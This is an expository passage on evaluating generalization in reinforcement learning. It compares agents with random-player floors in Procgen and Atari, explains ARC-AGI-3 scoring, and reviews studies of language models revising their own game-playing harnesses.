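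In one experiment, a language model proposed changes to a classifier for 200 rounds, and every change was tested on the same examples. With existing rules for accepting changes, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were not real improvements. A new rule requires stronger evidence as the rounds go on and reveals to the language model only which change, if any, was accepted. This rule accepted no false improvements, and its final classifier was about as good as the best one produced with the other rules. The approach is most useful for games with a fixed stock of levels, such as Sonic, where a designer cannot generate a new test set.

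## Comparing the score with that of a random player

A score on held-out levels can be precise and still leave open whether the agent learned anything that works there. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, therefore compared their agents with a player that chose every action at random. One of their games follows the dungeons of *The Legend of Zelda*. The player must grab a key and leave through a door before enemies kill it. The game has five levels designed by people, and the researchers wrote a generator for more. They trained agents on different sets of levels for 60 million steps. The table gives average scores, with an asterisk where the agent had trained on the level:

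| Test level | Best possible | Random player | Trained on level 0 | Trained on level 4 | Trained on levels 0–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 8.00 | 0.26 | 6.97* | −0.51 | 6.95* |
| Level 1 | 8.00 | 0.17 | −0.45 | 0.99 | 7.17* |
| Level 2 | 8.00 | −0.11 | −0.53 | 0.04 | 7.20* |
| Level 3 | 10.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.35 | 8.17* |
| Level 4 | 8.00 | 0.18 | −0.58 | 5.93* | 1.91 |
| Generated, medium | 4.40 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.98 |
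| Generated, hard | 6.87 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 2.37 |

Agents trained on a single level scored close to the maximum on that level. On other levels, they scored below the random player in seven of twelve cases and never beat it by as much as one point. Each score is an average of 120 episodes from four training runs, and the paper gives no error bars, so some of the small differences may be due to chance. Agents trained on four levels beat the random player on every level, but they still scored far below the maximum on unfamiliar ones.

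In Boulderdash, a game about digging for gems, agents trained on easy generated levels scored 0.98 and 0.68 on two of the levels designed by people. The random player scored 2.58 and 3.50 on the same levels, presumably because it often stumbled on gems, so the agents' scores are not evidence that they had kept any of their skill.

### A floor for each set of levels

A random player's score differs widely between games. It is zero in Justesen and colleagues' version of Frogger, where random moves almost never get the frog across the road and the river. In Procgen's Heist, a random player completes about a third of the levels, so an agent could get no benefit from its training and still score about 3 out of 10.

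Suppose an agent scores 7 on its training levels and 3 on held-out levels. The gap is 4 points regardless of how well a random player does. But if random play scores 0 on both sets, the agent has kept nearly half of its advantage over chance, while if random play scores 3 on both, the agent has kept none of it.

The two sets of levels may also differ in how easy they are for a random player. Let $\hat F_{\text{in}}$ be the random floor on the training levels and $\hat F_{\text{out}}$ the floor on the held-out levels. The gap then splits into three parts:

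$$\text{gap} = \big[\hat J_{\text{in}}-\hat F_{\text{in}}\big]-\big[\hat J_{\text{out}}-\hat F_{\text{out}}\big]+\big[\hat F_{\text{in}}-\hat F_{\text{out}}\big].$$

The first bracket is the agent's advantage over chance in training, and the second is its advantage on held-out levels. The third is a random player's gap between the two sets. This gap should be close to zero with many levels, but it can be noticeable with only a few hundred levels or episodes. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the random player's score on both sets.

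### Eight Procgen games, sampled and greedy

Keshari measured a random player's scores on both training and held-out levels in eight of the sixteen Procgen games. In each game, six PPO agents trained on 200 levels of the easy setting for 8 million steps. Three used the IMPALA network, and three used a variant that combines image features at several scales. Each trained agent then played 384 episodes on its training levels and 384 on a fixed set of 100 held-out levels. Each set of 384 episodes consisted of three seeded draws of 128. The random player played the same draws with the same program.

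The agents played everything twice, once with *sampled* actions, where the program draws each move from the policy's probabilities as PPO does during training, and once with *greedy* actions, where it always takes the most probable move.

To compare the agents with the floor, Keshari used Welch's t-test, which allows for different amounts of noise in the two averages, and Holm's correction, which raises the standard of evidence when testing eight games at once. If neither "above" nor "below" held, a further test checked whether the two scores were close enough to count as equal. Keshari fixed this plan after seeing results from one of the three draws and therefore does not call it a preregistration. The held-out scores were:

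| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 (above) | 17.89 (above) |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 (above) | 25.79 (above) |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 (unclear) | 3.19 (unclear) |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 (above) | 3.57 (unclear) |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 (above) | 0.60 (below) |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 (above) | 0.82 (above) |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 (unclear) | 2.28 (unclear) |
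| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 (unclear) | 0.45 (below) |

In Miner, the same six networks scored five times as much as a random player with sampled actions and about half as much with greedy actions. Every network beat the random player when sampling and scored below it when acting greedily. A researcher who tested only greedy actions would conclude that the networks had learned nothing useful for new levels.

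Greedy actions sometimes score higher than sampled ones, as they did in all six runs of FruitBot and five of six in BossFight, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. The results for BigFish and BossFight are unclear for a different reason than those for Heist: all their agents scored higher than a random player, but the two kinds of network performed so differently that six runs were too few to establish the average.

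The gap between training and fresh levels also depends on how the agent chooses its actions. In Miner, the gap was 1.55 points with sampled actions and 0.61 with greedy ones. The smaller gap is not evidence of better generalization, because greedy play scored only 1.21 on the training levels, where a random player scored 1.24. In Heist, greedy play had a gap of 0.71, but it scored worse than a random player on both sets of levels.

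### Two explanations for the greedy failures

An agent may score worse than a random player because it always makes the same choice on a given screen. As with the two buttons, it can then repeat a mistake that random play would soon escape. If "left" has a probability of 21% and "right" 20%, a greedy agent, which always picks the most probable action, goes left every time it sees that screen, even though the difference is only one percentage point.

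The other possible cause is that every Procgen game offers 15 actions, many of which have the same effect. In Miner, for example, three actions move the agent left. Suppose a policy gives each of these a probability of 20%, "up" 25%, and the remaining actions 15% in total. An agent that samples its actions from this policy goes left 60% of the time, but one that acts greedily goes up.

Keshari tested the second explanation by grouping equivalent actions. For each game, a program saved 400 positions from random play, tried all 15 actions from each position and compared what happened over five steps. The number of distinct actions ranged from 4 in FruitBot to 11 in StarPilot. Under a new greedy rule, the agent then chose the group with the highest total probability and took the most probable action in it.

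The new rule often chose a different action, on 38% of steps in Miner, 61% in CoinRun and 73% in Heist. But scores fell from 0.60 to 0.47 in Miner, from 3.57 to 2.71 in CoinRun and from 0.45 to 0.08 in Heist. The new rule was not significantly better in any of the eight games.

This result favours commitment as the cause but does not settle the question, because the program may have grouped some actions wrongly. In StarPilot, where sampled and greedy play score about the same, the new rule lowered the average from 17.89 to 14.70. This may be a sign of such errors, though the fall was not statistically significant. Two actions can have the same effect in every position that random play reaches but different effects further into a level. The program also left separate any actions that are equivalent only in some positions. Counting how often greedy agents return to a position they have just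 left would test the first explanation more directly.

The duplicate actions also make it hard to replace the floor with *entropy*, which many training programs already record. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities. With 15 actions, it ranges from 0, when one action is certain, to $\ln 15\approx2.71$, when all are equally likely. High entropy doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is acting more or less at random. In Miner, the agents scored well above the floor even though their average entropy was 77% of the maximum. About two thirds of that entropy came from spreading probability over actions with the same effect. In Heist, entropy was 95% of the maximum and the agents did play at about the level of chance, but distinguishing this case from Miner required comparing the scores with the floor.

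### What twelve codebases do

Because the action rule can determine whether an agent looks better or worse than chance, Keshari checked which rule other researchers use. The audit covered the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including the original benchmark and several methods described earlier, such as EDE and Impoola.

Eleven of the twelve projects test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions when testing agents trained with policy gradients. Only two set this rule explicitly. In the other nine, the line of code that runs the test does not specify it; three inherit sampling from a default setting, and six reuse the code that plays the game during training.

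The same six projects report a running average of scores from recent test episodes, collected while training continues. This average mixes scores from several versions of the policy, although none of the projects trains on its test episodes. They compute the training score the same way, so the two scores are at least comparable.

Keshari found no project that measured the training score with one rule and the test score with another, and does not dispute any published result. For agents with high entropy, sampling was usually the better choice. But someone who reuses a network in a program that chooses actions greedily by default could get a very different score without knowing why.

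### Heist after 25 million steps

Heist is the clearest example of how a random player's score can change the meaning of a gap between training and held-out scores. The agent gets 10 points for reaching a gem behind coloured locks and nothing otherwise. Keshari trained twelve more agents on it for 25 million steps, the usual length for the easy setting. With sampled actions, they averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on the held-out levels.

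The agents scored 6.94 on the training levels, where random play scored 3.54, and 3.00 on the held-out levels, where random play scored 3.15. They completed about twice as many training levels as a random player, but slightly fewer held-out levels. Without the random player's scores, the ratio $3.00/6.94\approx0.43$ could be misread to mean that the agents kept 43% of their skill on the held-out levels.

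The share of the agent's advantage over chance that carries over to new levels, or the *retained share*, is

$$\text{retained share}=\frac{\hat J_{\text{out}}-\hat F_{\text{out}}}{\hat J_{\text{in}}-\hat F_{\text{in}}} =\frac{3.00-3.15}{6.94-3.54}=\frac{-0.15}{3.40}\approx-4\%.$$

Keshari does not report this ratio. The percentages here are simple arithmetic on the published averages. The table gives them for the three games with longer training, using sampled actions:

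| Game | Training score | Training floor | Held-out score | Held-out floor | Gap | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 29.98 | 1.40 | 27.87 | 1.67 | 2.11 | 92% |
| FruitBot | 26.88 | −2.43 | 20.96 | −2.66 | 5.92 | 81% |
| Heist | 6.94 | 3.54 | 3.00 | 3.15 | 3.94 | −4% |

FruitBot agents had the largest gap between training and fresh-level scores, but they kept most of their advantage over a random player on fresh levels. Heist agents had a smaller gap, but on fresh levels they did not score measurably better than a random player.

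The 95% interval for the difference between the agents' held-out score and the floor runs from −0.73 to +0.44 points. Dividing by 3.40 gives a range of about −21% to +13%, so the agents may have kept up to an eighth of their advantage, or none. Because this range includes zero, the figure of −4% does not show that training made the agents worse than chance on new levels.

The ratio becomes useless if the agent barely beats the floor in training, because the denominator is then close to zero. With greedy actions, the same Heist agents scored 3.55 in training, 0.01 above the floor, and 0.92 on held-out levels. Their retained share would be about −22,000%. If the training score had been 3.53, it would be about +22,000%. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to the statistics of such quotients, explains that the confidence interval of a ratio has no finite limits if the denominator is not significantly different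 from zero.

The same problem affects the Heist agents trained for 8 million steps, which scored 4.42 in training and 2.88 on held-out levels. Their retained share is −31%, but their training score was not significantly above the floor, so the change in share from −31% to −4% is not evidence that longer training improved it. Longer training raised the training score by 2.5 points and left the held-out score almost unchanged.

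A high share can also accompany a modest score. After 8 million steps, the StarPilot agents retained practically 100% of their advantage but scored only 18.35 on held-out levels. After 25 million, they retained 92% and scored 27.87. They were clearly better at new levels after the longer training, so the retained share is useful only alongside the scores themselves.

The gap between training and held-out scores can mislead, as a comparison of the two networks in Heist shows. After 25 million steps, the gap was 4.47 points for the IMPALA network and 3.41 for the variant, a statistically significant difference. This does not show that the variant generalizes better, because the networks' held-out scores were about 2.7 and 3.3, and neither was clearly different from the random player's score of 3.15. More than a third of the difference in the gaps arose because the variant had learned the training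 levels less well.

### Floors that are harder to beat

Random play is a weak baseline because an agent can beat it by learning one simple habit, such as always moving forward. *The Arcade Learning Environment* included two other simple players for its Atari games. One holds down the same button for the whole episode, and the paper reports the score for the best button. The other does the same 95% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

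An agent can score far above random play and still do worse than a trivial strategy. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, random play scored 0.0 and the best learning agent in *The Arcade Learning Environment* scored 19.1. But always pressing the best single button scored 21.0, and adding a few random moves raised this to 22.5. In Tennis, random play scored −24.0 and the learning agents about −0.1, but doing nothing scored 0.0 because a player who never serves loses no points.

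Random play is sometimes a stricter test than a constant action. In Asteroids, always pressing the best button scored 140, while random play scored 1,527 and beat every learning agent. The highest score among several simple players is therefore a safer reference than the score of any one of them. The learning agents beat all three simple players in 40 of 55 games. Those agents used methods from 2012, but the comparison is just as easy to make with newer ones. Choosing the best button by its score introduces a small selection effect, which experimenters can avoid by choosing the button on the training levels and measuring its score on the held-out ones.

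A more flexible reference is an agent that trains normally but with the screen blanked out. Cobbe and colleagues trained such agents in Procgen to find out what score is "trivially achievable" in each game. A blind agent can learn which moves are useful on average but cannot respond to a particular level. In easy CoinRun, it scores about 5, compared with 3.28 for random play in Keshari's test. Running right and jumping is evidently enough to finish half of the levels.

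Some of the successes in Keshari's study look smaller when compared with the blind agent. The CoinRun agents scored 5.72 on held-out levels, 2.4 points above random play but only 0.7 above the blind agent. The Dodgeball agents scored 1.09, more than twice random play's score but less than the blind agent's 1.5. These comparisons are approximate because Cobbe and colleagues used a different program and different levels.

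In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) tested untrained networks. They drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several very small network architectures and had every resulting network play 20 episodes. Unlike a random player, such a network always responds to the same observation with the same action, and some of these rules happen to be good.

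Their tests covered five standard control problems. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, more than 3% of the simplest networks reached the score that counts as solved. At that rate, guessing weights finds a solution in about 33 attempts on average, so solving CartPole is a very small achievement for a learning method. In Pendulum, by contrast, the best of 10,000 networks of the largest design scored −635, far below the −140 that counts as solved.

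This method produces a range of scores, so the researcher must choose one as the floor. The average network may be very poor, while the best of 10,000 is already the result of a search. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) discusses using the whole range by reporting what share of randomly drawn policies an agent beats. But in a hard game nearly all random policies do badly, so every trained agent beats close to 100% of them and the measure no longer separates the agents. Oller and colleagues also tested only tasks with at most six numbers as input. It remains to be tested whether random weights would give a useful floor in games played from images.

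### Normalised scores

Researchers often build a floor into the score itself so that they can average over games with different scales. The usual formula is

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}} .$$

For Atari, $R_{\min}$ is a random player's score and $R_{\max}$ is a professional human tester's score. The random player gets a normalized score of 0 and the human gets 1. *ANO* (2026), a paper on a new training method, uses this formula for Atari and, for simulated robots, a variant that replaces the human with a trained expert.

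The adjustment for random play is large in some games. *Atari-5* (2022) lists a score of 12,850 for a random player in Atlantis and 29,028 for a human, so an agent that scores 13,000 has learned almost nothing. The adjustment is much smaller in Breakout, where a random player scores 1.7 and a human 30.5.

Papers usually take these values from a published list and do not measure them again. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), for instance, states that its random and human scores do not come from its own test runs. But the score of a random player depends on the rules of the test. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, random play averaged 33,058 points in Atlantis, more than the human in the later list. On the normalised scale, that random player would get

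$$\frac{33{,}058-12{,}850}{29{,}028-12{,}850}\approx1.25,$$

or 125% of human performance. In Crazy Climber the difference goes the other way, with 2,335 points in 2012 and 10,781 in the later list. One likely reason is how often the player acts. The random player of 2012 chose a new action on every frame, 60 times a second, so it rarely held a button long enough to get anywhere. A floor should therefore come from the same program, with the same time limits and action timing, as the score it accompanies.

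The choice of range also matters. *The Arcade Learning Environment* tried dividing each score by the random player's score. In Freeway, random play scores almost nothing, so ordinary scores of 10 to 20 became thousands and would have dominated any average. Using the lowest and highest scores from a group of simple players as $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ mostly avoided this problem. A value above 1 then means that the agent beat every player in the group.

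For Procgen, $R_{\min}$ is the blind agent's score. In easy Heist, $R_{\min}$ is 3.5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10, so Keshari's agents with 25 million steps have normalized scores of 0.53 in training and −0.08 on held-out levels. A negative score is worse than a blind agent's, but readers cannot see this if a paper reports only an average over many games. Keshari's agents with 8 million steps average 0.19 on held-out levels, but that average includes negative scores in Heist and Dodgeball and 0.72 in FruitBot.

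### How far the Procgen results extend

The main limitation of Keshari's study, as these low averages suggest, is how its agents were trained. Most had trained for about a third of the usual number of steps. They also played only 16 copies of the game at once, where the settings Keshari started from use 64, and the program did not rescale rewards as the usual version does. The CoinRun and BossFight agents were clearly weaker than Cobbe and colleagues' agents after the same number of steps. Better-trained policies often put most of their probability on one action, so sampled and greedy play differ less. The Miner result may therefore be typical only of agents early in training.

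The Heist result is less open to this objection because it persisted after 25 million steps. Those runs used 256 copies of the game, however, so training time is not the only difference between them and the shorter runs. Keshari points out that Cobbe and colleagues' held-out curve for easy Heist ends near 2, which is also no better than chance. In the comparison of exploration methods by Zisselman and colleagues, PPO scored 2.4 on held-out Heist levels and ExpGen scored 7.4. If a random player would have scored about the same in their tests, ExpGen learned something that works on new levels and PPO did not. On the same assumption, LEEP's 1.1 in Miner is about what a random player would score.

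In each game, all agents played the same 100 held-out levels, so the published intervals leave out the error from the choice of levels. Comparing the agent with the random player on the same levels cancels part of this error, because an easy level, such as a small maze with one lock, raises both scores.

Variation between levels in the agent's advantage over the random player can still matter. If that advantage had a standard deviation of 3 points across Heist levels, the choice of 100 levels would add a standard error of 0.3, about as much as all the sources included in the published interval. The 95% range for the retained share, roughly −21% to +13%, would widen to roughly −30% to +20%. The conclusion that the agents kept little or nothing would still hold, but a conclusion based on a smaller difference might not. When Keshari compared the held-out scores of the two Heist networks, even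 the three draws from the same hundred levels gave p-values from 0.028 to 0.27.

The study also covers only one training algorithm and half of Procgen's games. But measuring a random player's score takes minutes, so other researchers can easily check whether their own agents have the same problems.

### Using random play to vet a game

A random player can also show whether a game is worth using as a test. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) gave a random agent about 50 attempts at each of 43 planning tasks, with up to 1,000 steps per attempt. It reached the goal 39.9% of the time on average. It always succeeded in nine of the tasks and never succeeded in 13, so success in those nine isn't evidence that an agent can plan. An agent that also averages 40% might have learned nothing, or it might have solved several hard tasks and failed some easy ones. Finding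 out which requires comparing its results with the random agent's on each task.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, used random play to reject levels before release. In the first check, a program made up to 50,000 random moves to catch levels that anyone could finish by accident. The second check ran for a million moves and required every level after the first to remain unsolved.

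The designers then estimated random play's chance of success more precisely. A program explored each level and mapped its states, recording where each possible action led. When two sequences of actions led to the same state, the program merged them so that it did not have to follow each one separately. A complete map gives the exact probability that random play wins, and an incomplete map gives bounds on it. The designers required that random play solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

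The limit of 1 in 10,000 on a random player's chance of solving a level per attempt does not apply to the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial and is easy on purpose. In one game, a random player has a chance of exactly 1 in 355 of solving this level, so in 1,000 attempts it would have a 94% chance of solving it at least once. For a level at the limit, that chance would still be about 10%. Even with a strict limit per attempt, the agent therefore still needs to be compared with a random player that gets the same number of moves.

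*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared methods on the games from an earlier six-game ARC-AGI-3 challenge, allowing each method up to 4,000 moves per game. On the games that the organisers had kept private, a random agent solved a median of six levels over five runs. An agent based on a language model solved five in its single official run. This result is no evidence that the language-model agent was better than chance, though a difference of one level is too small to show that it was worse.

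An agent can beat a random player at a game that requires little learning, as Freeway showed. *GREMLIN* (2026), a system that generates games for training other learning programs, therefore trains two agents on each candidate game for 65,536 steps and keeps the game only if both reliably beat simple reference players, including one that always repeats the same action. Each agent plays 64 episodes against each reference player, and its average advantage must stay positive in at least 95% of 2,000 random redraws of those episodes. The paper notes that an agent may still pass in some games just by learning which action gives an immediate reward, so the filter does not ensure that a game rewards planning ahead.

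## Language-model agents tuned on some games and tested on others

In the experiments described so far, an agent learned one game and then faced new levels of it. Agents built on large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, can attempt a game they have never played, because their earlier training gave them general knowledge and some skill at reasoning. Researchers can therefore tune these agents on some games and test them on others.

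A developer can tune such an agent by training the language model's weights further, or by leaving the model unchanged and improving the *harness*, the program that shows the model each screen, keeps its notes, gives it tools and carries out its moves. A harness can overfit too. Suppose a developer sees an agent lose several games because it overlooks small buttons, and adds an instruction to click every small rectangle first. The instruction helps in new games with buttons but wastes moves in games where the rectangles are walls.

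A held-out game is a harder test than a held-out level. A new maze has the same controls, rules and goal as the old ones, but in a new game all of these may differ, so the agent can reuse only general habits, such as trying each control once and noting its effect. Games are also scarcer than levels because someone usually has to design each one. A test may use only 20 games, whereas a maze generator can supply thousands of levels.

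### The games and the score of ARC-AGI-3

Much of the recent evidence comes from *ARC-AGI-3*, the puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation screened with random play. Each turn, the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what these actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

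The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 *semi-private* games for testing commercial models. These models run on their companies' servers, so there is a small risk that the games leak. The foundation keeps another 55 *fully private* games for a competition.

The score rewards agents for using few actions. Ten people tried each game, and the median number of actions among those who completed level $\ell$ is the human baseline $h_\ell$. If an agent completes the level in $a_\ell$ actions, its score for the level is

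$$s_\ell=\min\big\{(h_\ell/a_\ell)^2,\;1.15\big\}.$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on that level. The test stops an agent once it has taken five times the baseline number of actions, so the lowest score above zero for a level is 4%. The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, where level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

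In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that completes only the first three levels at human speed scores $(1+2+3)/21\approx29\%$. One that completes all six but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%.

Scores vary widely between games. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had scores ranging from 0.6 to 100 on the 25 public games. The standard deviation of those scores is about 37 points, so an average over 20 such games has a standard error of about 8 points.

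### A harness built on three games

Before the launch, the designers hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

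*ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that a harness's performance on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, but the example is mixed. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on, so the 97.1% score is a case of transfer. The harness evidently suited some new games and not others, and good results on the three familiar games could not have predicted which.

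The designers distinguish two ways to overfit the benchmark. *Task-specific* overfitting means tuning an agent with knowledge of the public games and then testing it on the same games. As an extreme example, they released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying a person's moves, much as Brute replayed button presses on Atari. *Domain-specific* overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training it on thousands of imitations of them. Such an agent might do well on the hidden games and still be no better at anything else.

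A test on hidden games from the same benchmark detects only task-specific overfitting. Whiteson and colleagues argued that whether domain-specific overfitting is a fault depends on the target distribution. Preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games is good practice for somebody who only wants to win them, but the benchmark's designers count it as a fault because they want to measure how well a system adapts to any new task.

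### Models that build and revise their own harness

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, measured how well improvements to a harness transfer when a language model makes them without human help. They used seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of nine conditions. In each condition, the model built a harness from scratch three times and revised each one twice, which produced 27 *lineages* of three versions each.

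The model started with documentation, a program for calling a language model during play, and an instruction to score high while using little computation. It wrote the harness with OpenCode, a general programming tool that stayed the same throughout. The researchers checked that the harness could run and make moves in two games. If the harness failed, the model received the error reports and could try up to ten times to fix it.

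Each working harness played five public games, the *development games*, which an earlier project had picked at random. The model then received its own code, the scores, the costs and the records of play, and could change any part of the code or leave it alone. A second round followed the same steps. Every version also played the other 20 public games, but the model never saw those results.

The first versions averaged 26.13 points on the development games and 24.54 on the held-out games. After two revisions, the average had risen by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so on average the revisions may have done nothing for new games or may have helped considerably. On held-out games, nine lineages gained more than five points, three lost more than five, and 15 changed by less.

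The averages for each condition, rounded to whole points, differ greatly:

| Model and reasoning effort | First version, held out | After two revisions, held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 83 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 12 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4 | 1 |
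| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra contributed a large part of the overall gain. Without its three lineages, the average improvement on held-out games would be about 1.7 points.

Some revisions changed the held-out score a lot, which the averages don't show. In one lineage, GPT-5.6 Sol changed how its harness budgeted actions, stored notes and displayed the screen, and its held-out score rose from 29 to 54 in a single revision. In another lineage, the same model at higher effort replaced linked calls to the model with separate calls and a short memory. The cost per game fell from \$31 to \$7, and the held-out score fell from 44 to 22.

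The instruction to cut costs may explain some of the losses. The average cost fell from \$10.30 to \$7.57 per game, and nine of the 27 lineages became both cheaper and worse on held-out games. Chance during play also affects scores. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the 20 held-out games, its average score had a standard deviation of 4 points. A change of a few points in a single lineage is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement or decline.

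### The harness adaptation gap

To compare the two improvements, Lehmann and Vahdati define the *harness adaptation gap*. Let $H_0$ be the first version of a harness and $H_t$ the version after $t$ revisions, and let $J_{\text{dev}}$ and $J_{\text{test}}$ be the average scores on development and held-out games. The gap is

$$G_t=\big[J_{\text{dev}}(H_t)-J_{\text{dev}}(H_0)\big]-\big[J_{\text{test}}(H_t)-J_{\text{test}}(H_0)\big].$$

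After two revisions it was $8.42-2.80=5.62$ points, with a 95% interval from 1.78 to 9.77.

Rearranging the terms shows how this relates to the ordinary generalization gap:

$$G_t=\big[J_{\text{dev}}(H_t)-J_{\text{test}}(H_t)\big]-\big[J_{\text{dev}}(H_0)-J_{\text{test}}(H_0)\big].$$

The difference between development and held-out scores was 1.59 points for the first versions and 7.21 points after two revisions. $G_2$ is the increase in that difference. Subtracting the initial difference is useful because, with so few games, five can easily be a little easier than the other 20. If they are easier by the same amount for every version, the subtraction removes that amount.

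The experiment kept every revision regardless of its score, so picking lucky versions cannot explain this gap. The models probably fixed failures from the five games in ways that did not always help in other games. Code can store a lot of detail about particular games, and even the smallest revision added or removed 84 lines. The median was 449.

The five development games may also have been easier to improve on than the others. Their initial scores do not rule this out, because two games can have the same score while one needs only a small fix. The published interval reflects variation between lineages and treats the choice of games as fixed, so it doesn't cover this uncertainty. When Lehmann and Vahdati left out one development game at a time, the gap ranged from 3.02 to 7.84 points. Repeating the experiment with five different development games would be a stronger check.

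### Keeping the version with the best development score

The models were allowed to keep a harness unchanged, but none ever did. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore calculated the effect of keeping whichever of the three versions scored highest on the development games. This rule would have kept the first version in nine lineages, the first revision in six and the second revision in 12.

| Version used in each lineage | Average held-out gain over the first version | Lineages that got worse |
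|---|---|---|
| Always the second revision | 2.80 | 12 |
| Best development score | 4.53 | 5 |
| Best held-out score | 6.13 | 0 |

The 95% interval for the rule's gain is 0.81 to 8.68, which excludes zero. Selecting a version inflates its development score but not its held-out score, because the held-out games did not influence the choice within any lineage. But the researchers thought of the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a test on new lineages.

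Choosing by held-out score is not a realistic option because those games would no longer be held out. It gains 6.13 points, but selection inflates that figure.

The rule's success suggests that the models were better at producing useful revisions than at deciding when to use them. Development scores were informative enough to reject many bad revisions, even though they exaggerated the benefit of the others. Following the rule would have cost \$9.15 per game, compared with \$7.57 for always using the last version.

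### Other studies of harness revision

Wang and colleagues found no transfer on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent solves by typing commands into a computer. They divided 89 tasks into 45 for improving the harness, 10 for choosing among versions and 34 for the final test. On the test tasks, three models averaged 63.2% with both the original and revised harnesses, with individual changes of +1.2, 0.0 and −1.4 points. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could have missed a real improvement of a few points.

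They also ran an experiment in which the agent revised its harness while playing an ARC-AGI-3 game and was scored on that same game. Revising the harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools for themselves, such as one that lists what changed between two screens. These large gains are evidence of learning within a game. The experiment did not test whether a harness revised in one game would help in another.

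Lehmann and Vahdati summarise two other studies that found problems similar to the ones in their own study. In SEAGym, one schedule completed 39 of 40 planned updates while success on test tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points. In HarnessOpt-Bench, an agent's best validation score during its search was usually higher than the test score of the harness it submitted.

A method called RRSI did achieve transfer to held-out tasks. It ran for 20 to 40 rounds, limited how much each revision could change, and accepted a revision only if the improvement was large enough given the noise and the cost. Lehmann and Vahdati's models made two revisions with no such limits. The difference fits the results of their selection rule, but the studies also used different tasks and numbers of rounds, so the acceptance rule may not be the only reason RRSI transferred.

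Human-designed harnesses can also transfer, at least when they contain a general procedure and no advice about particular games. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts the next screen. The harness replays all earlier moves through this program and reports every wrong prediction. The model can use the program to search for a plan before making a real move, and the harness stops the plan as soon as a prediction fails.

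On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with Schema and 58.7% with Anthropic's ordinary programming harness. The public games are weak evidence of transfer, but the researchers also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public DiG-bench games with Schema and 11 with a basic harness. At maximum effort, it won all 21 with Schema and 19 with the basic harness. Schema checks predictions against past moves, which is useful in any game with consistent rules and may be why it worked on both benchmarks.

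### From below 1% to 100% on hidden games

Language models improved on unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games during 2026, far more than the revised harnesses did. At the launch in March, the best model scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models still scored only 0.43% and 0.18%. The foundation studied 160 replays and found that the models often mistook a new game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated a game about combining keys as the Atari game Breakout.

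Winning a level could reinforce an agent's false belief about the game. Opus 4.7 solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, and the agent never recovered. The first level was consistent with both the right rule and the wrong one, like the CoinRun levels with the coin at the end, but here the agent had to learn from that ambiguous evidence during a single game.

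ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes down. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compress the conversation when it gets too long.

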